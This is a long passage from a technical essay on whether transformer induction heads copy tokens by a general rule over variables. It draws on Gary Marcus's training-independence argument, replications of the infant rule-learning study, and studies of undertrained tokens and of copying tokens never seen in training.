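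Opiełka and colleagues did find heads that represented a relation more consistently across formats. Adding these heads' output made "sweet" more likely, whichever format the output came from. But only 6 of the 100 most consistent heads in this model were also among the 100 with the most influence on its answers. The consistent heads generally had weaker effects, so the most abstract representation of a relation was not what mainly determined the model's answers.

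Opiełka and colleagues did not test ABA and ABB problems, but symbolic induction heads are largely function-vector heads, so their labels may also depend on the prompt's layout. This would limit Yang and colleagues' claim without refuting it. A rule can apply to any tokens and still require a particular layout, just as a program can accept any names in a spreadsheet but fail if the columns are rearranged.

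### Letters without fixed meanings

In the experiments on large models, the models could draw on what they had learned about the tokens in training. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this prior knowledge too in *In-Context Algebra*, where they trained small transformers on facts about mathematical groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set and obeys certain laws. The hours on a clock form one, with 9 + 5 = 2. Each text contained 200 facts such as "kc = f", written with 16 letters, and the letters stood for different group members in each new text. A model could learn what "f" meant only from how it combined with other letters in the same text.

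If the fact had already appeared in the text, a single head was mostly responsible for the model's answer. It attended to the earlier answer and made that letter more likely. When Todd and colleagues transferred its output into texts with nothing to copy, the probability of the transferred answer rose by 0.91 on average, while no other head had an effect above 0.08. This head matches two letters instead of one and can match them in either order. If the text contained "ck = f" but not "kc = f", the head still promoted "f", though its average effect was smaller, at 0.48.

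This can produce a wrong answer in groups where the order matters. The head promoted the letter it attended to more than 97 per cent of the time, even when that letter was wrong. When Todd and colleagues inserted the false fact "kc = j" alongside the true one, the head promoted both "j" and "f". We would expect this of an operation that copies whatever is in a certain place, regardless of what it stands for.

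The head does not always copy, however. Every group has one identity element, which leaves the others unchanged, as zero does in addition. If the question includes this element, another head promotes both letters in the question, and the copying head suppresses the identity element's letter, leaving the right answer. The copying head's effect on a letter therefore depends on the letter's role in the text. This is compatible with a rule over variables, because any of the letters can have that role.

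The model also learned to answer questions that it could not solve by copying, often by using the laws of groups to rule out letters. It did much worse when it had to chain several facts together, getting about 60 per cent of answers right after 50 facts. It did fairly well on some structures that obey only some of the laws of groups, but failed on those that need not obey any. Without such laws, the other facts give little information about a missing one.

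Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a model pure variables, because the letters were interchangeable in training, much as the items were in Muşat and colleagues' data. All 16 letters occurred throughout training and in every role, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the copying head would work with a letter the model had never seen.

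## What makes something an operation over variables

Letters that never occurred in training would be a harder test for Todd and colleagues' copying head, and the psychologist Gary Marcus considers such cases decisive. He explains why in *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In his sense, an operation over variables applies to every member of a class, whether or not that member is familiar. For example, a computer's copy instruction lets an eight-bit processor copy 11111111 even if it has never handled a number ending in 1, because it does the same thing to each bit.

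### Mappings that rule out memorisation

Marcus focuses on what he calls universally quantified one-to-one mappings. A function is universally quantified if it applies to everything in its domain, such as all integers or all English verb stems. It is one-to-one if no two inputs share an output. Doubling a number is such a mapping, and so is adding "-ing" to a verb, which works even for an invented verb like "outgorbachev". The simplest is identity, $f(x) = x$, which copies its input.

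A function that tests whether a number is odd is universally quantified but not one-to-one, since it has only two outputs. The right answer for a new number is one the system has given many times before, so it might find that answer by comparing the number with others in its memory. In copying, the right answer to a new input is an output the system has never produced, so a system that freely copies new items cannot be relying on memorised answers. Marcus allows that a test for oddness might also be an operation over variables, but this is harder to tell from behaviour.

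He lists five things that a system needs in order to learn such mappings and apply them freely. It must be able to:

1. distinguish variables from instances, as algebra distinguishes $x$ from 7
2. represent relations between variables, such as $y = x + 2$
3. bind an instance to a variable, as we do when we set $x$ to 7
4. apply operations to arbitrary instances, so that copying works on any input
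5. extract relations between variables from examples.

A tiny network can meet all five. Suppose it has one input node connected to one output node, and each node's activity can be any number. The nodes are the variables, their activity levels are the instances, and the weight of the connection represents the relation. With a weight of 1 the network copies any number, and with a weight of 2 it doubles any number. Training can change only this weight, so whatever the network learns will hold for all numbers.

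Marcus accepts that neural networks can follow rules. He says that a network implements a rule if its connections copy every input, and he compares its wiring to that of a chip that copies. His objection is that the popular networks of the time were limited in what they could learn when they spread one variable over several nodes, for example with one node per binary digit or one per word.

### Why a network returned 1110 for 1111

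After learning that 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, most people say that 1111 goes with 1111. Marcus trained a network with one input node and one output node per digit to copy numbers ending in 0. When he gave it 1111, it generally returned 1110. That answer fits the examples, because the last digit of the output was 0 in all of them.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, had found the same with ten binary digits. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them. One trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, answered ten ones with nine ones and a zero. The network still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden nodes and layers, and the order of the examples.

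Marcus introduced the training space to say which generalisations are hard. We describe each input by its features, which here are the digits in each position. An input lies inside the training space if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the combination is new. After training on only 1010 and 0100, 1110 would lie inside the space, but 1111 would lie outside it because neither example has a 1 in the last position.

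The reason for the failure is in the rule by which these networks learn. Consider a network without hidden layers, where $a_i$ is the activity of input node $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from that node to output node $j$, and $t_j$ is the output that node $j$ should give. Its actual output is $y_j = \sigma(\sum_i w_{ji} a_i)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (t_k - y_k)^2$:

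$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \eta\,(t_j - y_j)\,y_j(1-y_j)\,a_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $a_i$ is zero in every example, the product is zero, and the weights leaving that node keep their random starting values. Marcus calls this input independence. The formula also contains no target or output except those of node $j$, so training the network's first output does not affect the weights into its fourth. He calls this output independence, and the two together training independence.

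Two features of training contribute to the answer 1110. The last input node is always off, so its outgoing weights never change. The last output node's target is always 0, so training keeps pushing its activity down. Nothing in the procedure favours treating the fourth digit like the other three. Hidden layers do not solve the problem, because the weights from the final hidden layer into each output node still change separately.

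Training the neglected node on another task is not enough either. In another simulation, an extra input node determined whether the network should copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. Marcus trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, but to copy only those ending in 0. It still could not copy 1111, even though its training had included inverting numbers that end in 1.

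### Sharing weights

The argument depends on the network learning each weight separately. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) instead used a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that applies the same weights at every position. After training on the even five-digit binary numbers, it copied all the odd ones correctly, whereas an ordinary network copied 12 per cent correctly. Because the weights were shared, what the convolutional network learned from the first four digits also applied to the fifth.

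A transformer shares some of its weights in a similar way. An attention head uses the same four matrices at every position and for every token, so learning to copy "cat" also changes how it copies "dog". But each token also has its own embedding and unembedding vectors. Unless the model uses one vector for both, prediction errors never update the embedding of a token that doesn't occur in training, just as they never update the weights from Marcus's silent input node. They do update the token's unembedding vector, but since the token is never the right answer, each update pushes its logit down.

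This suggests that copying an unseen token should be harder than recognising it. Results in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) support this. They proved that a transformer can learn to tell patterns such as AA from AB, even for symbols absent from training, while an ordinary fully connected network cannot. But they also proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to output unseen symbols, even when the whole task is to repeat the input. Adding an adjustable multiple of the identity matrix to each head's OV matrix corrected this failure.

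The positive result concerns a very wide one-layer network in which only the final layer learns, so it does not apply directly to language models. Still, it shows that Marcus's two kinds of independence can occur separately, since a network may overcome the problem with unfamiliar inputs and still have one with unfamiliar outputs.

### "A blicket is a blicket"

Marcus also tested the simple recurrent network, a design by the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman that reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", with a separate node for each word, and then gave it "a blicket is a". People continue with "blicket", but the network sometimes activated "rose" or "tulip" and sometimes activated no word strongly. It did no better even when it had already learned sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket".

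This is an induction problem. At the second "a", an induction head should attend to the token that followed the first "a", which is "blicket" (if that is a single token), and copy it. The head could do this even if its training data contained no sentences about blickets, provided it can copy that token.

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman replied that "outside the training space" can mean two things. One is using a familiar word in a new grammatical position, which his networks could do. In one simulation, "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb in 1,000 training sentences, but after 10,000 training steps the network predicted it as a possible continuation of "the girl talks to". The network had learned that "boy" behaves like "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" in other contexts, and some of those words had appeared as objects.

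Marcus meant the other sense, in which the input has features the network has never experienced. Elman expected networks to fail on such input. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes lack the neurons to detect them, and people cannot see infrared light. A new node for "blicket" is a bit like a new sense organ, whereas an infant who hears a new word has heard similar sounds before.

Elman's point about nodes that have never been active is reasonable, but his comparison does not cover the network that could invert a final 1 but not copy it, since that node was often active during training. The "boy" simulation also does not test copying. Many words can follow "the girl talks to", so the network only has to work out which class "boy" belongs to. In contrast, "a blicket is a" has only one correct completion, and the similarity of "blicket" to "rose" and "tulip" does not help the network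 find it.

### The experiment on infants

Training independence is a fault in a model of the mind only if people generalise freely. *Relations between Variables* therefore gives a prominent place to an experiment that Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to artificial sentences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". On average, they looked towards the source of the sentences for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. In a further experiment, infants also distinguished AAB from ABB, so they could not have been listening only for whether a syllable was repeated.

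Marcus concluded that infants can learn rules over variables, but the connectionists James McClelland and David Plaut disagreed in 1999. McClelland and Plaut accepted, as Mitchell and Bowers point out, that a network generalises only if old and new items produce overlapping activity somewhere inside it. But the overlap need not be in the input. For example, infants might register whether each syllable is the same as the one before, so that "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" both become "different, then same". An ordinary statistical learner could then recognise the pattern.

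This leaves open how the infant, or the network, detects sameness. Marcus discusses a model with built-in units that compare any two words. He says these units perform operations over variables because they work for all words before any experience. A theorem in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) shows why some learners could not acquire this ability. Suppose a learner sees only two-letter words without Y or Z, and swapping Y and Z in the second position alone would not change how it learns. The swap leaves the training words unchanged but turns YY into YZ, so the learner must give YY and YZ the same rating.

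This theorem does not apply to a transformer, which uses the same embedding for Y in both positions, so exchanging the letters in only one of them makes a difference. An induction head's QK circuit is also a sameness detector, but its weights are learned in training. McClelland and Plaut were therefore right that networks can learn internal codes that support generalisation. If the detector works for every token, though, it is also an operation over variables by Marcus's standard.

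The infant result now looks doubtful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for 6.60 seconds with the unfamiliar pattern and 6.52 seconds with the familiar one, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The syllables came from an English speech synthesiser, which might have made them harder for Dutch infants. But Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, with a procedure that followed the original less closely, and found strong evidence of no effect.

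I therefore put little weight on the claim that seven-month-olds learn such rules in two minutes. Marcus's account of what networks can learn does not depend on it, because adults can complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", and the equations for training a network are the same whatever infants can learn.

### The induction rule and content independence

We can write the rule for an induction head in Marcus's terms. Let $V$ be the vocabulary:

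$$\forall A \in V,\ \forall B \in V:\quad \text{after } A\,B \ldots A,\ \text{predict } B$$

If A has occurred several times with different successors, we can take B to be the most recent one. The rule is universally quantified over both variables, but it only compares A with other tokens, whereas it has to output B. For any fixed A, the mapping from B to the prediction is the identity function, Marcus's main example of an operation over variables. The mapping from pairs of A and B to predictions is not one-to-one, because "cat sat … cat" and "dog sat … dog" both lead to "sat". Success with new tokens in place of B is therefore stronger evidence against memorisation than success with new tokens in place of A.

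The renaming test for the x y z x circuit gives us a way to define equal treatment exactly. Let $\pi$ be any permutation of the vocabulary, and let $\pi(x)$ be the text $x$ after we have replaced each token $t$ with $\pi(t)$. If $\ell_c(x)$ is what a circuit adds to the logit of token $c$ after the text $x$, the circuit is content-independent if

$$\ell_{\pi(c)}(\pi(x)) = \ell_c(x)$$

for every token, text and permutation, with the weights held fixed. If "Paris" becomes "seven" throughout the text, "seven" must receive exactly the support that "Paris" had.

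*Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) defines a similar property for entire models. With a vocabulary of a and b, such a model must give the texts aab and bba the same probability. The paper calls this far too strong for most practical uses. A model with this property could not give "the" a higher probability than a rare word before either had appeared in the text. So we should not expect a whole language model to be content-independent, but its induction circuit might be.

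The condition that the weights stay fixed is essential. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that if we rename the tokens and rearrange their embeddings and unembeddings to match, the model's predictions change only in name. This holds for any such transformer, even one that has memorised its training text, because we have only relabelled its vocabulary. Content independence requires "seven" to fill the same role as "Paris" while keeping its own embedding.

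Content independence is not enough for following the induction rule, since a head that writes nothing at all satisfies the equation. It is also stricter than the rule requires. Suppose that a head attends to the right token and its OV table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head supports the second token more strongly than the first, so it does not satisfy the equation. It still copies every token in its vocabulary, because it always gives the most support to the token it should copy. A digital computer similarly tolerates small differences in voltage. For a trained head, we therefore need to know how much its treatment of tokens varies and whether that variation ever makes it give the most support to the wrong token.

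### The ideal circuit and the five requirements

The hand-built circuit for x y z x meets the first four of Marcus's requirements by construction. A trained model has to earn each of them:

| Requirement | What meets it in the hand-built circuit | What needs evidence in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish variables from instances | Separate blocks for the current and previous token, which any token can fill | That later heads can keep the two apart when the residual stream adds them together |
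| Represent relations between variables | A matching table that compares tokens for identity, and an OV table that copies | That the weights contain these relations, or something close to them |
| Bind instances to variables | The previous-token head, which fills the previous-token block | That the head does this reliably and that the result counts as binding |
| Apply operations to arbitrary instances | Equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries in both tables | That matching and copying work for every token in the vocabulary |
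| Extract relations from examples | Nothing, because we chose the weights ourselves | That training produces the circuit, and that it extends to items outside the training space |

The fourth requirement is the hardest to establish, because no finite set of successes proves that a circuit works for every token, and the tables of real heads are uneven. It also requires us to distinguish new strings from new tokens. A random string can be new to a model that has seen each token in it thousands of times. In Marcus's terms, such a string lies inside the training space if we treat the identity of the token at each position as a feature. Completing the string shows that the model has not memorised the sequence, but does not show that it could copy an unfamiliar token.

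As for the fifth requirement, a model extracts the induction rule from examples in its training text. The repeated string only supplies values for A and B, to which the model applies the rule already in its weights. Muşat and colleagues' experiment shows that training can produce nearly the ideal circuit, and Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that matching can extend to unfamiliar items. Neither experiment shows that a model can copy a token it never had to output in training, which is the equivalent of Marcus's final 1.

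## How evenly copying works across common, rare and untrained tokens

An induction head may copy some tokens less reliably than others because its vectors have too few dimensions to distinguish every token, or because training never taught the model to output some of them. A model with the first problem could still follow a general rule within its limits, but one that copies only what it has practised copying looks more like Marcus's network, which returned 1110 for 1111.

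### What a narrow head can copy

A head that treats all $V$ tokens of the vocabulary exactly alike has an OV table of the form

$$M = aI + bJ$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ has a one in every cell. The number $b$ is the support that each token gives to every token, and $a$ is the extra support it gives to itself. $J$ turns any vector whose entries add up to zero into the zero vector, so $M$ simply multiplies such vectors by $a$. They make up a space of $V-1$ dimensions. Unless $a$ is zero, then, the rank of $M$ (the number of independent dimensions in its output) is at least $V-1$, or 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

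A head whose internal vectors have 64 numbers has an OV table of rank at most 64, so it cannot treat all tokens exactly alike. Adding more heads does not fix this, because the model computes its logits from a residual stream that is also much narrower than the vocabulary.

But the induction rule only requires the right token to get the most support, and in principle two dimensions are enough for that. Suppose each token has its own vector of length 1, and the support one token gives another is the dot product of their vectors. As long as no two vectors are the same, a token gives itself a support of 1 and every other token less than 1. With 50,000 vectors evenly spaced around a circle, however, the right token would get only $1-\cos(2\pi/50{,}000)$, or about $8\times10^{-9}$, more support than its nearest neighbours. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round their support to the same number.

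Sixty-four dimensions separate the tokens far better. If the 50,000 vectors point in random directions, the closest other token to a typical token scores about 0.5, and the closest pair in the vocabulary scores only about 0.66. If nothing else affected the logits, multiplying the scores by 20 would then give the right token more than 99 per cent of the probability.

If token vectors were random, a head of normal size could therefore copy every token correctly, though not evenly. In trained models, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors, so the vectors nearest to a given token's are closer than in this calculation. This may partly explain why the head tested in *Induction in Both Directions* gave the right token the most support only about one time in five.

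Matching should need less precision than copying. To find the earlier A, the head only has to tell it apart from the other tokens in the text, but its output has to single out B from the entire vocabulary.

### Induction strength, token by token

An experiment on a small attention-only model shows how uneven copying can be in practice. The model had two layers, 256 numbers per position and eight heads per layer, which leaves each head 32 numbers. Each test text consisted of ten random tokens, then A and B, then ten more random tokens, and finally A again. For comparison, the model also received the same text with everything before the last A shuffled, so that B still occurred but almost never right after A. The induction strength is the difference in the log odds of B:

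$$S = \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{intact})}{1-P(B \mid \text{intact})} - \log\frac{P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}{1-P(B \mid \text{shuffled})}$$

A strength of 3, for example, means that the original order makes the odds of B about 20 times higher.

The experiment covered the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, with each token used as A in 256 texts and as B in another 256. Strength varied widely from token to token in both positions, but it was quite high for almost all of them, so the model was not saving space by handling only a few tokens. The lowest-numbered tokens in a vocabulary tend to be common ones, though, so we can infer little about rare tokens from this result.

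The effect also leaked to tokens similar to B, with a strength roughly halfway between that for B and that for random tokens. Some leakage is expected from a narrow head, because it cannot raise the logit of one token without also raising those of tokens with similar vectors. But strength dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour and then only slightly from there to the fifteenth, whereas leakage alone should produce a more gradual decline. Perhaps the model also gives a bonus to tokens that are present in the text. Such a bonus would have to interact with the induction head's output, because B was present in the shuffled text too and a fixed bonus could not explain the drop.

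The experiment also tested two ideas about how the model fits both A and B into the residual stream at B's position. One is that the previous-token head stores a compressed copy of A in a part of the stream that B does not use, much as in the hand-built circuit for x y z x. A rough copy of A is good enough for matching, but B has to be preserved well enough to identify it among all tokens. If this idea is right, strength should vary more among tokens in position B than in position A, but it varied about equally in both.

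The other idea is that the previous-token head subtracts A, leaving B − A. The induction head uses the −A to find this position and copies B − A to the end of the text, where A's embedding is already present, so the sum is B. This requires both vectors to pass through very narrow heads almost unchanged, which also seems unlikely. The evidence against the separate-storage idea is not decisive, because a token whose embedding is hard to distinguish from others could do badly in both positions.

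### Long strings and large vocabularies

Larger models do not always copy random strings well. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters a string of 1,024 random tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, its average loss was 13.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The model typically gave the right token about a twentieth of the probability that a uniform guess would, even though both copies together fit within its training length. It did better on shorter strings.

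The model could have copied many tokens correctly and still produced that result. A model trained on English gives most tokens far less than a uniform share of the probability when they appear in a random place, so the tokens it fails to copy can push the average above 10.8. The average does not show which tokens the model missed.

Godey and Artzi trace much of the difficulty to the model's last step, where it multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix. During training, the prediction errors, one for each token in the vocabulary, pass back through the same matrix, which compresses them into the stream's much smaller number of dimensions. In a model with 135 million parameters, more than 99 per cent of the training signal, measured by the length of the gradient, was lost in this step.

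To see whether this affects copying, Godey and Artzi trained models of that size on texts that each repeat one randomly chosen symbol. A model that followed the rule "repeat the last symbol" would be right every time after the first symbol. With 576 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34 per cent accuracy. Godey and Artzi think small models can represent patterns like this but fail because they cannot learn them.

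They then added a component that points to a position in the text instead of choosing from the vocabulary. If it puts weight $\alpha_\tau$ on position $\tau$, the probability it gives to token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha_\tau$$

and the model mixes this with its usual prediction. Once the component has chosen a position, whichever token stands there gets the probability. This step is the same for every token by construction, although the choice of position still depends on learned vectors.

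With the new component, the model learned to repeat the symbol at every vocabulary size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention also repeated random strings almost perfectly at all the lengths tested. On short strings it had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The component did not help models that read single bytes. Their vocabulary of 257 tokens is smaller than the width of their residual stream, so their last layer does not compress the errors in this way. This suggests that ordinary models copy poorly because they have too many tokens for the width of the stream.

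### Tokens that training missed

The tests so far mostly used tokens that the models had seen many times, but real vocabularies also contain tokens that hardly ever occur in training. Developers usually build the vocabulary first, from a separate sample of text, using byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A username that appears thousands of times on a website in the sample gets its own token, but the model learns nothing about it if the developers leave that website out of the training text. The method also leaves fragments such as "TheNitrome", which almost never occurs outside the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

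In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched models with public weights for such undertrained tokens, of which "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a well-known example. They first selected the 2 per cent of tokens whose vectors looked least trained. For example, if a token never occurs in training, its embedding may stay near its small starting value or shrink towards zero. They then tested these tokens with very repetitive prompts that make a model almost certain to repeat an ordinary token, and counted a token as a failure if its probability stayed below 1 per cent in every prompt.

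| Model | Where its vocabulary comes from | Tokens that failed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 0.20% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Made from the model's own training data | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI vocabulary | 2,450 | 1.62% |

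The failures depend more on training than on the strings. GPT-J and Phi-2 could not repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", but the token was not a confirmed failure in GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's vocabulary but trained on different text, and it failed on almost 18 times as many tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the test on 49,575 OLMo tokens instead of only the suspicious ones, and 191 failed. The measurements they had used to find suspicious tokens closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training.

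A token can appear often in a model's input during training without the model learning to output it. This is especially clear for the start-of-text token in Jamba, a model that combines attention with a recurrent design. The token's embedding shows that it occurred in training, as expected if it opens every text. But a model never has to predict the first token, and the highest probability Jamba gave the start-of-text token in any of the tests was about one in 100 million. Marcus's network had the same trouble with a digit it had never had to produce.

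Untrained tokens get such low probabilities because training keeps pushing down the logit of any token that is never the right answer. Land and Bartolo add that the output vectors of these tokens come to share a direction, which the model can use to give the whole group very negative logits. An induction head may attend to the right place and still raise the token's logit too little to overcome this.

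Newer models still have undertrained tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They tested every token in ten models with public weights and counted a token as faulty if the model could not repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, 17.2 per cent of tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 11.9 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B were faulty. These figures cannot be compared with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can copy a token correctly and still miscount its characters.

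Tang and colleagues repaired faulty tokens without changing the model, by replacing each one in the input with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same string. They repaired 85 per cent of the faulty tokens by choosing the best split for each one separately. A model that fails on a string as one token can often handle the same string in familiar pieces, much as a person can copy an unknown word letter by letter.

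Splitting tokens can also do harm. When Tang and colleagues simply removed the merges that create faulty tokens, many normal tokens split as well, and 6 to 10 per cent of previously working tokens began to fail. For example, without the merge that produces "rastructure", "Infrastructure" became three tokens and failed the test. The model's success therefore depends on how a string is tokenized, even when the string is an ordinary word.

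### Why an unseen token is hard to output

Studies of released models cannot easily separate the induction head's failures from those of other components. The copying failure that Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved is easier to interpret because their model only has to repeat a single token. For example, after training on A, B and C, it has to output D when given D.

With only one token to attend to, attention plays no role, and everything depends on what the head writes. Let $w_x$ be the vector for token $x$, used for both input and output, and let $S$ be the set of training tokens. Leaving aside a term that lowers the logits of other tokens, early training changes the head's OV matrix roughly by

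$$\Delta W \approx \eta \sum_{x \in S} w_x w_x^\top$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. For an unseen token $u$, the change in the head's output is

$$\Delta W\, w_u \approx \eta \sum_{x \in S} (w_x^\top w_u)\, w_x$$

If the vectors have very many dimensions and start out random, $w_u$ is almost at right angles to all the training vectors. Every dot product in the sum is then close to zero, so training has almost no effect on how the head handles $u$. With this many dimensions, the loss on unseen tokens barely improves at the start of training, even while the loss on familiar tokens falls.

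Their repair adds a learned multiple $bI$ of the identity to the OV matrix, so the head also writes $b\,w_u$, which points in the same direction as the output vector for $u$. Training on familiar tokens sets $b$ to a good value, and the same $b$ applies to unfamiliar ones. Marcus's network with a single connection generalises for the same reason.

The theorem is less of a problem for real language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. If $n$ random vectors $w_x$ of length 1 lie in a space of $d$ dimensions, and $n$ is much larger than $d$, the sum of $w_x w_x^\top$ over all tokens is close to $(n/d)I$. Ordinary training on many tokens can therefore produce something like the identity term that Boix-Adserà and colleagues added by hand. They found that some heads in a trained GPT-2 had weight matrices with unusually strong diagonals, and that the copying failure got worse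 as the vectors got longer.

But a model also changes its token vectors during training, which creates another problem. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the output vectors of unseen tokens become nearly identical. Take two tokens $i$ and $j$ that are never the right answer. Training pushes both away from whatever the model is computing, by nearly the same amount each time. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, then shrinks whatever difference remains between them. For simple gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues proved that

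$$\lVert w_j' - w_i' \rVert \le (1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p)\,\lVert w_j - w_i \rVert$$

where $w'$ is the vector after one more step, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, $r$ is the maximum length of the vector that the last layer reads, and $p$ is the highest probability that the model still gives to either token. Once $p$ is small enough, the vectors get closer with every step. In experiments with a more usual training method, they converged even without weight decay.

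Lazić and colleagues tested what this does to copying by training ten-layer transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" The models had to write out their reasoning, which meant repeating the symbols. At the end, some or all of the symbols were tokens that had never occurred in training:

| Type of model | One unseen symbol | All symbols unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Fails | Fails |
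| With a shortcut that copies input vectors to the output | Works if training used enough different symbols | Fails |
| With token vectors frozen at their random starting values | Works | Works, and better with the shortcut |

An ordinary transformer either left out the unseen symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. The shortcut, which is related to Boix-Adserà and colleagues' repair, fixed this but did not help when all the symbols were new, apparently because the model could no longer tell them apart. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols learned to copy a single unseen symbol but later lost the ability, while those trained on 9,600 kept it.

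The models with frozen vectors are the most interesting for Marcus's challenge because they show that a transformer can output a token it never had to output in training, even without the shortcut. Their attention and MLP layers learned to copy familiar tokens in a way that extended to new ones, as long as training did not damage the new tokens' vectors.

Resetting all the token vectors every 100 steps also worked if the model had the shortcut or the symbols were varied enough. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) proposed resetting them only early in training, after finding that models at first learn to use arbitrary new tokens from context but lose this ability with further training. In Lazić and colleagues' logic problems, an ordinary transformer lost this ability soon after the resets stopped, whereas a model with the shortcut usually kept it. Freezing the vectors or constantly resetting them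 is unattractive for a general language model, which benefits from learning what its tokens mean.

The same convergence appears in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens that their developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle) was 0.78 between these tokens' vectors and 0.09 between those of ordinary tokens. In the largest model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest model further on logic problems, the model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

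### Copying without a vocabulary

If the trouble lies in the vectors that link a model to its vocabulary, it should disappear when there is no vocabulary. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* tests a task of this kind. Each item in a text is a fresh vector of random numbers, so an item practically never occurs twice. The last item, $e$, resembles one earlier item $e_{t}$, and the model has to output a transformed version of the item that came next:

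$$e = C e_{t} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t+1} + \varepsilon$$

Here $v$ is the right answer, $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are random noise, and the matrices $C$ and $W_V$ stay the same throughout. There is nothing to memorise about particular items.

Standard transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned this almost as well as the noise allows. Their previous-token heads and induction heads developed together, just as the loss suddenly dropped. Several kinds of network without attention did much worse, even with 30 times as many training steps.

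The paper also suggests why training might favour even treatment. It analyses a simplified model in which the previous-token head is already in place and training adjusts only the matching weights. Under certain conditions, these weights converge on the direction that makes the smallest gap between the right match and a wrong one as large as possible for weights of a given size. The hardest cases in the training data therefore determine the solution. The result assumes that training succeeds and that its later stages are well behaved, and it covers only matching, not output.

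In a further experiment, researchers froze the internal layers of a transformer trained only on the random vectors and gave it new input and output layers. It then learned to label handwritten characters from examples, reaching 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. What the frozen layers had learned therefore also applied to very different material.

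These results are good evidence that the matching and copying in an induction circuit need not be tied to a list of familiar items, but they do not fully answer Marcus. The test vectors are new, but they come from the same distribution as the training vectors, so each number in them lies in a familiar range. The output is also a vector, and training uses every part of it, so no possible answer has its own output weight that could go untrained. The handwritten characters were further from the original data, but the model could use them only after its new input and output layers had learned to translate them into a form the frozen circuit could handle.

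### Whether these are limits of performance

Someone who thinks induction heads follow a rule over variables could reply that no physical machine follows such a rule perfectly. A computer's copy instruction fails when the machine runs out of memory, but nobody concludes that the instruction applies only to small files. The failure depends on how much the computer has to store, not on whether it has copied the file before, and adding memory would fix it without changing the instruction.

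Some failures of induction heads may reflect limited precision rather than the lack of a general rule. A model that copies short random strings well and long ones badly may have a general rule but too little precision to find the right place among 2,000 others. Uneven copying strength among common tokens is also compatible with a general rule, as long as the right token still gets the highest score. Computers store some numbers more exactly than others because they have a limited number of digits, and a copying head with vectors of 64 numbers must also lose precision somewhere. If this loss makes the head promote a similar token instead of the right one, limited precision can still explain the failure, provided that a wider head with the same kind of weights would get it right.

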